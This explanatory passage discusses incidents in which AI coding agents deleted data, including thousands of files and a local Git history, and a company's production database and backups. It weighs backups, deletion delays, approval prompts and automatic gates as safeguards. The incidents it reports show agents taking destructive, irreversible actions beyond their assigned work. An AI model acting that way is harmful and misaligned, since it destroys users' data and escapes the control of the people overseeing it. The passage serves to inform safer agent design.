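A copy on GitHub, a website that stores Git projects, would have helped less than many Reddit users assumed when they blamed the developer for not keeping one. The developer admitted not using GitHub properly. Git's surviving index, its list of tracked files, had 7,221 entries, about 15% of the number of live files deleted. Some of the other files belonged to Git itself, and the rest, perhaps including the price data, would have needed a separate backup. The script had also deleted most of the local `.git` folder, including the stored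 contents and the history, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a repository on the same machine isn't an independent backup.

It is unclear how much the developer recovered. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* mentions suggestions to try recovery software or Windows shadow copies but reports no definite result.

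### Conditions for a usable undo

A copy helps only if it includes everything the agent can change. In all three incidents, the obvious place to copy would have been the wrong one. Shlegeris ran his agent on the laptop, but it broke the desktop. PocketOS's database was on Railway's servers, so a copy of the developer's computer wouldn't have contained it. In the September case, a copy of the mirror would have saved the 7,332 unwanted files. An agent's rights and passwords may let it change much more than its task involves, and the copy has to cover all of that.

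The agent must also be unable to change or delete the copy. One request could delete PocketOS's backups along with the data, and the script could write to the folder containing the local Git history. An agent with root access can also change or delete snapshots on the same machine. Having a separate backup machine fetch the data is safer than having the developer's computer send it, because the developer's computer then doesn't need a password for the backups.

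Someone also has to try restoring the copy. PocketOS would have learned from a trial that its latest usable backup was three months old. It would also have learned how long a restoration takes, which matters to a company whose customers are waiting at a counter. For a change to a system component, the trial should include a restart, on a virtual machine if possible.

The age of the backup determines how much work is lost. With a tested nightly backup outside Railway, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

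Actions that cannot be undone from a copy need a delay or someone's approval. A delay works only if it is longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. That would have been long enough for the founder, who noticed within minutes, but too short for a company whose staff came back on Monday. For an archive that people open once a year, even a month may be too short.

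Delays also have drawbacks. The provider has to store deleted data until the delay ends, and someone who has published a password by mistake wants it gone at once. Other actions can wait only briefly, such as sending an email that the recipient needs within the hour. For a payment or a firmware update, asking for approval first is often the only protection left.

### The case against asking first

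Requiring approval for every action that might be irreversible can fail because people tire of prompts. Even Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, admits that she understands the temptation to approve everything at once.

Requiring human approval might not have prevented any of the three incidents. Shlegeris saw what the agent had done to his desktop and let it continue. In the September case, the developer would probably have seen a prompt to approve clearing out the old mirror, which was part of the assigned job. At PocketOS, the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person would have had to look up which database it referred to. The agent could also have been asked to look this up.

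Prompts also stop an agent when nobody is there to answer them. Yan couldn't run Google's Gemini CLI unattended because it waited for someone to sign in, and an approval prompt would stop an overnight agent in the same way. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous. If an agent has removed the old kernel and is waiting for permission to install the new one, a power cut could leave the machine with no kernel to boot. It is safer to ask once, before the upgrade starts, and then let it finish.

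An automatic gate doesn't have to wait for a person, but a very strict one may block nearly everything. Ray describes calibrating the gate on known examples to guarantee a low rate of missed violations, and notes that the gate may meet the guarantee only by refusing every action. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% this way requires at least 99 examples of real violations. Irreversible disasters are rare, so a company may never collect that many of its own.

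Supporters of approval can reply that these are arguments against asking too often or too vaguely, and that a harness could request approval only for the few irreversible actions. But the harness would need a way to identify those actions, which providers could supply by labelling each operation with its reverse and the time allowed for undoing it. Until they do, a harness has to treat an unfamiliar deletion as final.
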